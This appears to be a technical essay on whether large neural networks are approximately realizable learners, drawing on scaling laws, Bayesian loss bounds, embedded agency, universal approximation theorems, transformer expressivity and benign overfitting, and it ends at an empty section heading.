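# Scaling laws, overparameterization and whether large networks are approximately realizable learners

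## Realizability and the argument from scale

In machine learning theory, a learner is in the realizable case when the process that generates its data is one of the hypotheses it can represent. Many theorems that guarantee good predictions or decisions assume this. The assumption is harmless in a textbook exercise but hard to believe of a program that learns about the physical world, because the world contains the program and is far more complicated than anything the program can represent.

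The argument from scale is a reply to this difficulty. Neural networks are functions with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters, and a network with enough of them can come very close to almost any function. Large language models, which are networks trained to predict text, also make smaller errors as they grow, along curves regular enough to extrapolate. Together, these facts suggest that a large network does not need the exact truth among its hypotheses, because one of them is nearly as good. The argument depends on what "close" and "nearly as good" mean, so this section defines them first.

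### Hypothesis classes and losses

Take a learner that knows only biased coins. Its hypothesis class, meaning the set of predictors it can represent, has 99 members: a coin that lands heads with probability 0.01, another with 0.02, and so on up to 0.99. (For a network, the hypothesis class is all the functions its weights can express.)

Suppose the data come from a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. That coin is in the class, so the problem is realizable. If the coin instead repeats its previous result nine times in ten, the learner is misspecified, because every member of the class treats each flip as independent of the last. Agnostic learning theory covers both cases because it requires no assumptions about the truth. In exchange, it offers a weaker, best-in-class guarantee that the learner will do nearly as well as the best member of its class, however far that member is from the truth.

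Comparing predictors takes a score. The usual one for language models is cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Someone who knows that the first coin is 70% heads still can't foresee the individual flips, and pays 0.611 nats per flip on average. This is the irreducible loss, the loss that the true predictor would still have. A learner that predicts 50% pays 0.693 nats. The difference of 0.082 nats is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra cross-entropy loss from predicting with q when the truth is p. For a single flip,

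KL(p‖q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and in general

loss of q = irreducible loss + KL(p‖q).

The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. Averaged over the data, it is the reducible loss.

The reducible loss can have several causes, each with a different remedy. Suppose a learner is trained on 100 flips of the 70% coin, 64 of which are heads. The member of the class that fits these data best is the 0.64 coin, whose expected loss is 0.008 nats per flip higher than the true coin's. This difference is estimation error, the extra loss from choosing a member of the class on finite data, and more flips would shrink it. If the learner searches for the best fit in small steps and stops early, at 0.60, optimization error adds another 0.014 nats per flip, which further training would remove. The approximation error is the loss of the best member of the class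 minus the loss of the true predictor, and it is zero here because the true coin is a member.

The approximation error is positive for the memory coin. Half of that coin's flips are heads in the long run, so the best member of the class is the 0.50 coin, with a loss of 0.693 nats per flip. A predictor that knew the rule would have a loss of 0.325, so the approximation error is 0.368 nats per flip. More data or training can't reduce this error, but adding coins whose bias depends on the previous flip would eliminate it, because the class would then contain the true rule.

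The case that matters most for large networks lies between these two extremes, where no class contains the truth but larger classes come closer to it. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) studies a learner with a network of finite width n on data generated by a network of infinite width. The learner's loss is at most the sum of the irreducible loss, a misspecification error (here, the approximation error) and an estimation error. In the version of the bound in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), the misspecification error is at most about 3K/n when the learner stores its weights finely enough, where K measures the complexity of the source. For K = 100, this limit is 0.1 nats at a width of 3,000 and 0.01 nats at 30,000, whatever the amount of data. The estimation error is inversely proportional to the number of examples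 and grows only logarithmically with n. So every finite network in this setting is misspecified, but the misspecification error goes to zero as width grows. This is a toy source, though, and nobody knows the value of K for human text.

This suggests calling a learner approximately realizable when some member of its class lies within a stated small distance of the truth. The statement must also specify the distance measure and the input distribution, since changing either can change the answer. *Deep lifts* (2026) gives an example in which the target is a halfspace, a function that takes one value on one side of a flat boundary and a different value on the other. The networks are continuous, so each must be badly wrong somewhere near the boundary, and none comes within any tolerance below 1 of the target at every input. The class therefore fails under a worst-case measure. It still does well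 under an average measure, because networks can match the target closely on all but a small fraction of inputs, and a theorem in the same work gives a generalization rate that depends on the size of that fraction.

### The Bayesian bound

A Bayesian learner starts by giving each member of its class a prior probability. It predicts with a weighted average of their predictions, and after each observation it shifts weight toward the members that predicted well. For such a learner, "realizable" means the truth has positive prior probability. Game theorists call this property a grain of truth when the learner is predicting other agents' behavior.

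The main guarantee takes two lines to prove. Let w be the prior probability of the true process P. The learner's probability for any sequence of observations is a sum over all members of the class, and one term of that sum is w times P's own probability for the sequence. Hence

learner's probability ≥ w × P's probability.

Taking negative logarithms turns probabilities into total losses:

learner's total loss ≤ P's total loss + ln(1/w).

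The total excess loss, over any number of observations, is at most minus the logarithm of the truth's prior probability. If the coin learner gives its 99 members equal weight, it can lose no more than ln 99, or 4.6 nats, to the true coin, ever. Over a million flips that is less than 0.000005 nats per flip. Since the expected excess is a sum of KL divergences and the sum is finite, the learner's predictions must converge to the true probabilities. (A learner that spreads its prior over the whole continuum of biases gives each exact bias a weight of zero. It needs a modified bound, which grows with the logarithm of the number of flips.)

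When the truth has no prior weight, ln(1/w) is infinite and there is no guarantee relative to the truth. But the proof doesn't assume that P is true, so the same inequality holds for every member of the class. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the members as experts whom the learner trusts to different degrees, so it can't fall far behind an expert without coming to copy that expert. On the memory coin, the coin learner therefore always stays within 4.6 nats of the 0.50 coin, but after a thousand flips it is roughly 370 nats behind the truth.

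This kind of bounded loss doesn't imply sensible beliefs either. Consider a source that produces one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of every long run of heads, about two thirds of all flips so far are heads, so the learner settles on a coin with a heads probability near 0.67 just before a longer run of tails begins. It then drifts to 0.33 and back again, and never converges, although its loss stays within the guaranteed bound relative to each of the 99 coins throughout. Demski and Garrabrant list perpetual oscillation among the things that can go wrong without realizability, along with miscalibrated probabilities and mistaken inferences about hidden variables and causes.

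### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant hold that an agent that is part of its world must be in this position. They contrast such an agent with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which weighs every computable environment against its observations. AIXI is uncomputable, and it gets its good properties by being much bigger than anything it has to learn about. An agent that is part of its world can't be bigger than that world. To model the world in every detail, it would have to model itself in every detail, and the self-model alone would need to be as big as the agent.

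The second half of the objection concerns self-reference. They illustrate it with a map of a road still under construction, whose builders see the map and then build the road to prove it wrong. No map can be accurate in this case, however much paper the mapmaker has. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), made a similar point on the podcast AXRP (2021) and added one about computation. A learner has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each hypothesis must require less computation than the learner does, which makes the learner too complex to appear in its own hypothesis class. She described Bayesian agents as holding a "dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity, since they give that claim probability one.

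Demski and Garrabrant themselves point out a gap in the size argument. A description can be much shorter than the thing it describes, so a small agent might know the exact laws of physics and the initial state of the universe but be able to work out the consequences only roughly. They answer that this would no longer be Bayesian knowledge, because a Bayesian knows all the consequences of each hypothesis and needs them to score it. That seems right, but it moves the difficulty from what an agent can represent to what it can compute.

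Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. It matters a great deal to Kosoy, because she wants alignment to rest on provable guarantees, and virtually all theoretical work on reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards) had assumed the realizable case. Her framework, infra-Bayesianism, lets a hypothesis describe one aspect of the world without specifying the rest. Steven Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, calls her approach "desiderata-first", meaning that she states precise criteria for safety and then looks for algorithms that provably meet them. He contrasts it with the more popular approach of starting from a likely algorithm and asking how to make it safe. Realizability comes up as soon as one tries to prove something, but someone who starts from the algorithm may not encounter it for a long time. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025),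 in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, come to the problem from AI engineering. They want agents that can negotiate and cooperate with other learning agents, and they treat getting a grain of truth as a central obstacle.

The doubters include several commenters on *Embedded World-Models*, the blog version of the relevant chapter of *Embedded Agency*. One questioned whether an embedded agent must lack an exact model. Another accepted the problem but doubted that ideal theories could help, arguing that an ideal theory of this type amounts to the rule "search all practical strategies and follow the best", which is not itself a practical strategy. A strong chess player may make the same moves as someone who consults every living chess player and weighs their advice by past results, but the strong player isn't following that procedure, even approximately. A third commenter replied that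 exhaustive search of chess is also impossible, but that cutting the search off after a few moves gives a decent chess program.

That exchange is relevant to large networks, which nobody designed as Bayesian learners. Their resemblance to Bayesian learners may or may not mean that any of the theory applies to them. Demski and Garrabrant accept that AIXI is informative about agents that roughly update over a roughly adequate set of hypotheses, but they say that embedded agents also face different kinds of problems that a better approximation would not solve. The argument from scale in effect assumes that a rough approximation is enough.

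### The argument in five premises

Stated carefully, the argument needs five claims.

1. A large enough network contains a predictor close to the truth.
2. Training finds that predictor, or one about as good.
3. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a model's loss to its size and its quantity of data, show the model-limited part of the loss heading to zero. What remains is noise in the data.
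4. A small average loss means a small error wherever guarantees and actions depend on the prediction.
5. The distribution that the network fits in training is the environment it will face, including the other agents in it.

If all five hold, a large network is approximately realizable in a useful sense, and the objection from embedded agency loses most of its practical force. The first three concern the loss on the training distribution. The last two, which get much less attention, extend that result to the situations where anyone would want to use it.

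Premise 1 is about what the class contains, and premise 2 is about what a learner achieves with it. A class can contain the true function without the learner finding it, even when the data are noiseless. Rosenfeld's *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) considers noiseless problems where the true function is in the class by construction. If training were perfect and the data determined the answer, the error would drop abruptly to zero once there were enough examples. If the data left some uncertainty, the error would decline smoothly toward zero. But if the learning procedure itself is deficient, the error can level off above zero.

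Premise 3 depends on reading a loss curve correctly, and the coin learner shows how a curve can be misread. On the memory coin, its loss flattens out at 0.693 nats. More than half of that is approximation error, but someone who saw only the curve might conclude that the source was pure noise, because a perfect predictor has exactly the same loss on a fair coin. A series of ever larger classes is better evidence than a single class, since it can show that the plateau moves. Even so, *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) concludes from the steady gains of larger language models that the models are misspecified, on the grounds that if bigger models trained on more data keep doing better, the source must be more complex than the models. This sounds like the opposite of the argument from scale, but the two are compatible, because a model can be misspecified at every size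 while its distance from the truth shrinks toward zero, as in the infinite-width example. Continued improvement is evidence that the gap is closing and also that some of it remains, but the slope alone doesn't determine how large the remaining gap is.

For premise 4, suppose a coin is fair except that it always lands tails after twenty heads in a row. A learner that predicts 50% every time has a reducible loss of about 0.0000003 nats per flip, which no ordinary measurement would detect. But after twenty heads, which happens about once in two million flips, the learner still predicts 50% when tails is certain, and an opponent who knew the rule could wait for that moment to offer a bet.

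The objection from self-reference applies again to premise 5. Suppose the coin always lands on whichever side the learner has just forecast as less likely. The learner's log loss is then at least 0.693 nats on every flip, however many hypotheses it has and however long it has trained. The coin isn't random, and an onlooker who could see the forecasts would predict it perfectly. This coin is contrived, but people and programs that respond to predictions about themselves are common. Demski and Garrabrant write that in ordinary machine learning, realizability may be unrealistic, but one can usually assume it without contradiction, whereas among agents that model one another, the assumption itself may be inconsistent. The argument from scale has to address this difference.

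## Universal approximation and what it costs

Premise 1, that a large enough network contains a predictor close to the truth, rests on universal approximation theorems. Mathematicians proved the main ones between 1989 and 1993. They don't give the required network size, however, and approximating an arbitrary continuous function of many variables would take a far larger network than anyone could build.

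### What the theorems guarantee

The simplest case has a single input. Suppose a function g on the numbers from 0 to 1 is never steeper than a slope of M. A threshold unit outputs 0 until its input reaches a set point, and 1 from there on. If the set points are ε/M apart and each unit is weighted by the change in g since the previous set point, the weighted outputs add up to a staircase that equals g at every set point and differs from it by at most ε in between. *Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025) states this as a theorem about a network with M/ε units, rounded up, in one hidden layer (a layer between input and output). With a slope of at most 1, 100 units are enough for an error of at most 0.01.

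Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved a general version for sigmoidal units, which include smoothed threshold units. Given enough units, a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function of any number of variables, each between 0 and 1, to within any chosen tolerance at every input. Hornik (1991) extended the result to any continuous, bounded, nonconstant activation function (the function each unit applies to its input) and to any compact set of inputs, meaning a bounded set that includes its boundary. In 1993 Moshe Leshno and colleagues proved that a continuous activation function works if and only if it is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because a one-hidden-layer network of polynomial units is itself a polynomial of the same degree, however wide it is.

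For every target and every tolerance, there is a width that suffices. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that this doesn't imply that one width suffices for every target, and in fact no single width does. A network of 100 threshold units on a single input has at most 101 flat steps. If the target is a sawtooth that swings between 0 and 1 two hundred times, two neighbouring turning points must fall on the same step, and the network is off by at least 0.5 at one of them. A wider network can fit that sawtooth, but it will fail in the same way on a sawtooth with enough swings.

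Universality is a property of an infinite sequence of hypothesis classes, one for each network size, whereas approximate realizability concerns a single class and target. Merging all the sizes into one class makes learning harder. Sutherland shows that a universal class of binary classifiers can reproduce any labelling of any finite set of inputs, so no fixed number of examples is enough to learn the class under every distribution.

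A language model meets the theorems' conditions easily, since there are only finitely many texts of bounded length. Sutherland's example is that some network closely approximates the next bit of a very smart human's reply to any text of up to 128,000 bytes. The same is true of some enormous decision tree, which is in effect a lookup table, and there are about 10 to the power 308,000 byte strings of that length to look up. Closeness also carries over to the loss. If a network's score for each possible next word is within ε of the true log probability, its own log probabilities are off by at most 2ε, so the KL divergence is at most 2ε nats. (This assumes that the truth never gives a word a probability of exactly zero.)

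*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical work, grants that representational capacity is not the bottleneck. It objects that the theorem covers a fixed function on a compact domain, whereas natural systems have open, shifting domains. The objection about domains has little force against a model that reads texts of bounded length. But a target that changes over time is a real problem that belongs with premise 5.

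Nearly all large language models are transformers, which the classical theorems don't cover directly. A transformer turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers and passes the sequence through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention layers mix information between positions, then feed-forward layers process each position separately with the same weights. Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019), in *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, proved that transformers are universal approximators despite this weight sharing. Their theorem covers continuous functions on a compact domain, with sequences of a fixed length and trainable markers for each position, and it measures error on average over the inputs. Each block needs only two attention heads of size one and four feed-forward units, but the network must be allowed any number of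 blocks.

The proof divides the input space into small cubes and stores an output for each. For n tokens of d numbers each and cubes of side δ, this construction needs on the order of n(1/δ)^(dn) layers. Ten tokens of two numbers each, with a δ of 0.1, require about 10²¹ layers. Yun and colleagues show that no construction can avoid this exponential growth if the target is assumed only to be continuous.

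### The price in parameters

A smoother target costs less. Suppose the target has s bounded derivatives and depends on d variables between 0 and 1. Cut the space into cells of side h, of which there are (1/h)^d, and fit a polynomial in each. The error is then about h^s. With N parameters the number of cells is proportional to N, so h is about N^(−1/d) and

error ≈ N^(−s/d).

The exponent gets worse as d grows, which is called the curse of dimensionality. This affects any method that stores its approximation in a finite number of bits, not just polynomials. N bits can encode at most 2^N different functions, and Siegel (2022), in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, cites a classical theorem that this many functions can't approximate all the smooth ones with an error below order N^(−s/d). Siegel proved that very deep networks of fixed width can reach an error of order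 P^(−2s/d) with P parameters, but their weights need more digits as the network grows. Real models store each weight in a fixed number of bits, typically 16 or 32, so they can't keep up this rate indefinitely.

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, found a much better rate for functions with a finite value of C, which is calculated by writing the function as a sum of waves, multiplying the size of each wave by its frequency, and adding the results. On a ball of radius r, some network with n sigmoidal units in one hidden layer approximates such a function with a mean squared error of at most (2rC)²/n. The typical error therefore falls as n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions. This is because the function is an average over infinitely many possible units, and a random sample of n units estimates that average with an error that depends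 on the sample size, not the population size, as in an opinion poll. However, the units must be chosen to suit the target. Barron also proved that a method that fixes its n building blocks in advance can't beat a rate of n^(−1/d) for the whole class, where d is the number of dimensions.

The table gives the number of parameters for an error of 1% when every constant in these formulas equals 1. A network in Barron's theorem has (d + 2)n + 1 parameters, and n is 10,000 here.

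| Target | d = 2 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One derivative (s = 1) | 10⁴ | 10⁴⁰ |
| Two derivatives (s = 2) | 100 | 10²⁰ |
| One derivative, very deep network, unlimited precision | 100 | 10²⁰ |
| Barron's class | 40,001 | 220,001 |

No computer could store 10⁴⁰ numbers, and 20 dimensions is tiny by the standards of images or text. The number of units in the last row can also grow exponentially with dimension because, as Barron warned, C is often exponentially large in d. If 2rC is 2²⁰ instead of 1, then 1% error at d = 20 takes about 10¹⁶ units. C is guaranteed to be finite if the function has well-behaved derivatives up to an order just above 1 + d/2, which means order 12 at d = 20, but the ordinary rate would also be good for a function that smooth. Barron did list many functions for which C grows only in proportion to d or its square root, and showed that sums and compositions of functions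 stay in the class under certain conditions. His theorem identifies functions that can be approximated with few units, but it doesn't establish whether the true predictor of human text is one of them.

### One pass and many

These counts assume a fixed input length. Another limit appears when the input gets longer and the network stays the same. A transformer without intermediate steps sends its input once through a fixed number of layers, which complexity theorists compare to a circuit of logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve with a number of gates polynomial in the input length. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proves that one pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if its arithmetic precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. It attributes the limit to parallelism, which also makes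 transformers practical to train at large scale, and predicts that any massively scaled-up architecture will face similar limits. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone uses.

Finding the final order of five cups in a row after a list of rearrangements probably lies outside TC⁰. A person can do it by following the list one step at a time. A circuit of fixed depth has to do it in a constant number of parallel rounds, however long the list is, and most theorists believe this is impossible. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) derives the same limit for an even simpler task, in which the input describes two chains of links and the network must name the end of the chain that contains a given link.

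These results rest on the unproven assumption that TC⁰ is strictly smaller than the class NC¹. Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, still lists it as an open question whether TC⁰ contains every problem solvable in polynomial time. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a limit that needs no conjecture in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. They showed that with a constant number of bits of precision, a single pass can solve only problems in AC⁰, a provably smaller class than TC⁰ that lacks majority gates. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with the first unconditional lower bounds for text-generating transformers with more than one layer.

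This is consistent with Yun and colleagues' theorem, which fixes the length of the input and lets the depth grow. A real model has a fixed depth and a long but finite input. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate limits on serial computation for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. In one pass, the version with 27 billion parameters performs at most 11,662 operations in sequence at its maximum input length, and doubling that length would add only 20. The limit for the version with 1 billion parameters is 4,490. The larger model has 27 times as many parameters but a limit only 2.6 times as high, so parameter count is a poor guide to how much serial computation a network can do.

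A model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps (a chain of thought) and reading them back in. For instance, a transformer can simulate a computer by writing one token for each step the computer takes. The transformer adds up the computer's past moves to find which memory cell it is accessing, searches its own output for the computer's last visit to that cell, and reads what the computer wrote there.

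How much chain of thought adds depends on the number of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, found that it adds little when the number of steps is proportional to the logarithm of the input length. When the number is proportional to the length itself, a transformer can track any system with finitely many states, including the cups. With polynomially many steps, transformers with an idealized form of attention solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers solve in polynomial time. For the softmax attention of real models, Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof that transformers can simulate any computer program if the number of steps is unlimited. Models can also add steps without writing them out. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews designs that run the same layers repeatedly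 on their own internal state, which can also carry out any polynomial-time computation.

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training transformers on permutation composition, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation. Even shallow models succeeded when they wrote out intermediate steps, but without those steps the models needed great depth or failed altogether.

For premise 1, this means a language model has two hypothesis classes: what it can compute in a single pass, and the larger class it can compute by writing out its reasoning first. In ordinary training on text, it predicts each token in a single pass, so its training loss reflects the smaller class. If a document gives a long list of cup shuffles and then the answer, without any working, the answer may be out of reach in one pass at any fixed depth. A pseudorandom sequence, which looks like noise but comes from a short program,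 is an extreme case. The same model may get the shuffle answer right when it can reason in writing, so its training loss understates what it can compute in use.

### Parity: represented but not found

These results concern which weights exist. Parity functions show how much those can differ from the weights that training finds. In one example, each input is a string of 100 bits, and its label depends on a secret subset of the positions. The label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise.

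A small network with 100 hidden units can represent any such function exactly, so the approximation error is zero and the problem is realizable. The input weights are 1 for positions in the subset and 0 elsewhere, so each hidden unit receives the number of ones in the subset. The thresholds are 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100, and the output weights alternate between +1 and −1, so the output goes 0, 1, 0, 1 as the count rises. Learning the subset also takes little data. Each example gives one linear equation in 100 unknowns, so linear algebra can recover the subset from little more than 100 examples.

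People train networks by gradient descent, which changes each weight in the direction that reduces the average loss, but here the gradient contains almost no information about the secret subset. With labels coded as +1 and −1 and squared error as the loss, the subset affects the gradient for a given weight only through the correlation between the label and the network's sensitivity to that weight. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible parity functions, and no two of them are correlated, so the squares of the sensitivity's correlations with all of them add up to its mean square. If that is 1, the average squared correlation is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a typical correlation is about 2⁻⁵⁰, or 10⁻¹⁵. A batch of m examples estimates the correlation with a random error of about 1/√m, so detecting the signal takes around 10³⁰ examples. With fewer, the gradients are practically the same whatever the subset is.

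The loss on a typical parity function would therefore stay near 0.693 nats per label, as the coin learner's loss did on the memory coin. The coin learner's loss was due to approximation error, but here the class contains the true function and training fails to find it.

The argument is about typical secret subsets, so it doesn't rule out easier cases. If the subset has only three positions, there are 161,700 candidates, a typical correlation can be as large as 1/400, and a feasible batch can detect it. Li and colleagues also report that single-layer transformers learned the parity of a whole string, which is one particular function and treats all positions alike, as attention tends to do. But Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers can't compute parity at all if each attention head reads only from its highest-scoring position. Written steps help with learning as well as computing. If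 the training examples show the running parity after each bit, the model only has to learn whether each position flips the previous value.

Finding good weights can also be hard in cases less extreme than parity. Sutherland notes that minimizing squared error on a dataset is NP-hard even for a single unit of the most common type, so probably no efficient algorithm does it in every case. *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (Boche, Fojtik and colleagues, 2025) proves that no algorithm can exactly recover from data every function that networks with real-valued weights represent. This result is less of a problem for the argument from scale, because the obstacle largely disappears when approximate answers are acceptable or the weights take only finitely many values. Gradient descent does find good solutions to many practical problems, so those problems must differ from secret parities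 in some way that helps it.

### The reply from structure

Real data may not resemble these worst cases. A photograph has millions of pixels, but they depend on far fewer things, such as the objects in view, their positions and the lighting. *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (Nagler and Langer, 2026) proves the best possible rates for smooth functions on sets of low intrinsic dimension. In these rates, the dimension of the set replaces the number of input variables. If data with 20 variables lie on a two-dimensional surface, the 10⁴⁰ parameters in the table fall to roughly 10⁴.

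Composition helps in a similar way. Suppose that a function of 20 variables is built from 19 functions of two variables, which combine the inputs in pairs, then combine the results, until one number is left. If none of them amplifies errors, their errors at worst add up, so for a total error of 0.01 each must be accurate to 0.01/19. If each function has one derivative and the constants are 1, that takes about 3.6 million parameters per function and 69 million in total, and people routinely train networks of that size.

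The mathematics is sound, but Nagler and Langer assume the structure and don't measure it in natural data. The evidence that text and images have it is mostly indirect. Networks of feasible size predict them well, which they could hardly do if the targets were arbitrary functions of that many variables. (Some theories of scaling laws go further and try to infer an effective dimension from the slope of the loss curve.)

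Circuit theory offers a more general form of the reply. According to Sutherland, if a computer can evaluate a yes-or-no function of bits in T steps, some network of size on the order of T² implements it, whatever the number of inputs. For a million steps that is about 10¹² units, far fewer than 10⁴⁰. So a function needs a very large network only if it takes a lot of computation, however many variables it has. But this brings back Kosoy's objection that each of a learner's hypotheses must take less computation than the learner has. Text records the results of physical events and of other people's thinking, and predicting it as well as possible might take far more computation than any network performs. Premise 1 requires that the predictable part of the data take little computation to produce, or at least to approximate. The approximation theorems can't establish that, so the evidence has to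 come from the losses that trained networks reach.

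## Overparameterization and perfect fit to training data

Image classifiers often have many more parameters than training examples, and gradient descent regularly brings their training error to zero. Such networks are overparameterized, meaning they have enough parameters to fit the training set exactly. A perfect fit is weaker evidence for premise 2 than it looks, because it shows only that training found weights that give the right answer on the training examples. A network with those weights could still predict poorly on all other inputs.

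### Fitting a sample and fitting a distribution

A problem is realizable on the sample when some member of the class gets every training example right. This is much weaker than being realizable on the distribution. Suppose each rule in a class answers "yes" to the numbers on some finite list and "no" to every other number between 0 and 1. If the right answer is always "yes", a learner can fit any training set by listing its numbers. But a new random number has no chance of being on the list, so every rule in the class gets practically every new case wrong.

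Neural networks can also fit arbitrary samples with relatively few parameters. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n distinct examples of d numbers each. The network combines the d inputs into a single number that differs for every example, so the examples can be ordered by that number. Each of the n hidden units stays at zero until just before one example and rises from there. The learner can therefore set the output weights in order, using each unit's weight to correct the answer for that unit's example without changing the answers for earlier ones. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, this takes 103,072 parameters.

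They then showed that ordinary training fits arbitrary labels. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained several standard networks with unchanged settings. One of these, a version of the image network Inception with 1.65 million parameters, reached 100% accuracy on the training images whether the labels were true or random. On new images, it scored 86% after training on true labels and 10%, which is chance level, after training on random ones. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a version of Inception fitted 95% of the random labels.

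We therefore can't tell from zero training error which of the two situations a learner is in. With random labels, the true predictor gives each class a probability of 10%, and the network can represent it by setting all its output weights to zero. The approximation error is therefore zero, and the irreducible loss is ln 10, or 2.30 nats per image. Training instead finds a predictor that fits the noise, so all of the excess loss on new images is estimation error.

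One possible reply is that gradient descent reaches only a small part of the class, so the effective class is simple even if the nominal one isn't. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the random-label experiment counts against this. A learner with a simple class does about as well on new data as on its training data. It can't predict random labels on new data, so its training error would also have to be high, but the networks' training error was near zero. They add that no bound on the gap between training and test error could explain good performance when labels are noisy. If the best possible classifier errs on 10% of cases, a learner with no training errors has a gap of at least 10 percentage points, however much data it has.

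### Choosing among perfect fits

When many settings of the weights fit the data exactly, predictions on new data depend on which one training reaches. Linear regression is the simplest case to work out. Suppose there is one training example, with inputs (2, 1) and output 5. Any coefficients a and b with 2a + b = 5 fit it, including (2.5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 1). For a new input of (1, 0), these predict 2.5, 0 and 2. Gradient descent that starts from zero changes the coefficients only in proportion to the training inputs, so it moves along the line through (0, 0) and (2, 1) and stops at (2, 1). *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) explains that gradient descent from zero always ends at the exact fit with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients.

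They also calculated the error of this smallest fit for large problems with n examples and p coefficients. The inputs are independent with a variance of 1, σ² is the variance of the noise, and r² is the sum of the squared true coefficients. With γ = p/n, the excess squared error is

σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1, and

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1.

The table uses r² = 5 and σ² = 1. In the middle column, the learner has every input that matters, so its class contains the true function. The last column uses their second formula, for a learner that lacks some of these inputs. The missing share of r² is 1/(1 + γ), which shrinks as the model grows.

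| Coefficients per example (γ) | Excess error, no inputs missing | Excess error, some inputs missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 35.3 |
| 1.1 | 10.5 | 36.4 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Always predicting zero | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The error peaks near p = n, where there is only one exact fit and it needs large coefficients to reproduce the noise. Past that point there are many exact fits, the smallest of them shrinks as p grows, and less of the noise gets into the predictions. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) found this second fall in error in neural networks and other methods, and called the pattern double descent because error usually also falls while the model is still small.

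Even with double descent, a larger model can do worse than a smaller one. In the middle column, the best models have far fewer coefficients than examples. In the last column, no model with p < n beats predicting zero, and the best has about five coefficients per example. Extra coefficients help there partly because they reduce the approximation error, which is 5/(1 + γ). At γ = 5, the total error is 4.6, of which only 0.8 is approximation error and the rest is estimation error.

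In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when excess error goes to zero even though the learner fits all the noise. Roughly, the inputs must vary a lot in a few directions and very slightly in a huge number of others. Suppose there are 10,000 examples, 100 directions with a variance of 1, and a million directions with a variance of 0.0001. The exact fit with the smallest norm spreads the noise over the million small directions. New inputs barely vary along any one of these directions, so the fitted noise adds about 1% of the noise variance to the error. Estimating the 100 important coefficients adds another 1%, and the fit understates those coefficients by about 1%.

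In general, with k large directions, the noise adds an error of

σ²(k/n + n/R), where R = (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ²,

up to a constant factor. The sums run over the variances λᵢ of the remaining directions, so R is simply the number of those directions when their variances are equal. Overfitting is benign when both fractions go to zero and the total variance, relative to the largest λ, is small compared with n.

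This result concerns estimation error, and it assumes a lot about the target. The average output must be an exactly linear function of the inputs, so the model class contains the true function. The important coefficients must also lie in the large directions. If the target depended on the million small directions instead, 10,000 examples couldn't determine it, and the smallest fit would miss nearly all of it. Hastie and colleagues found the most favourable case for large models under a similar assumption, where the target depends on a few hidden factors and the inputs are noisy measurements of those factors. The error then keeps falling as p grows, because more measurements average out the noise.

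Bartlett and colleagues warn that their theorems don't directly apply to deep networks. Even for linear models, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) shows that whether a perfect fit predicts well can depend on the norm and the distribution of the inputs. Explanations of deep learning often appeal to a preference for "simple" fits, but Sterkenburg and colleagues object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual fit, such as a small norm, with good prediction. The preference helps if the target resembles the fits that training tends to produce. Premise 2 needs this substantive assumption about the world, which overparameterization doesn't justify.

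### Are language models overparameterized?

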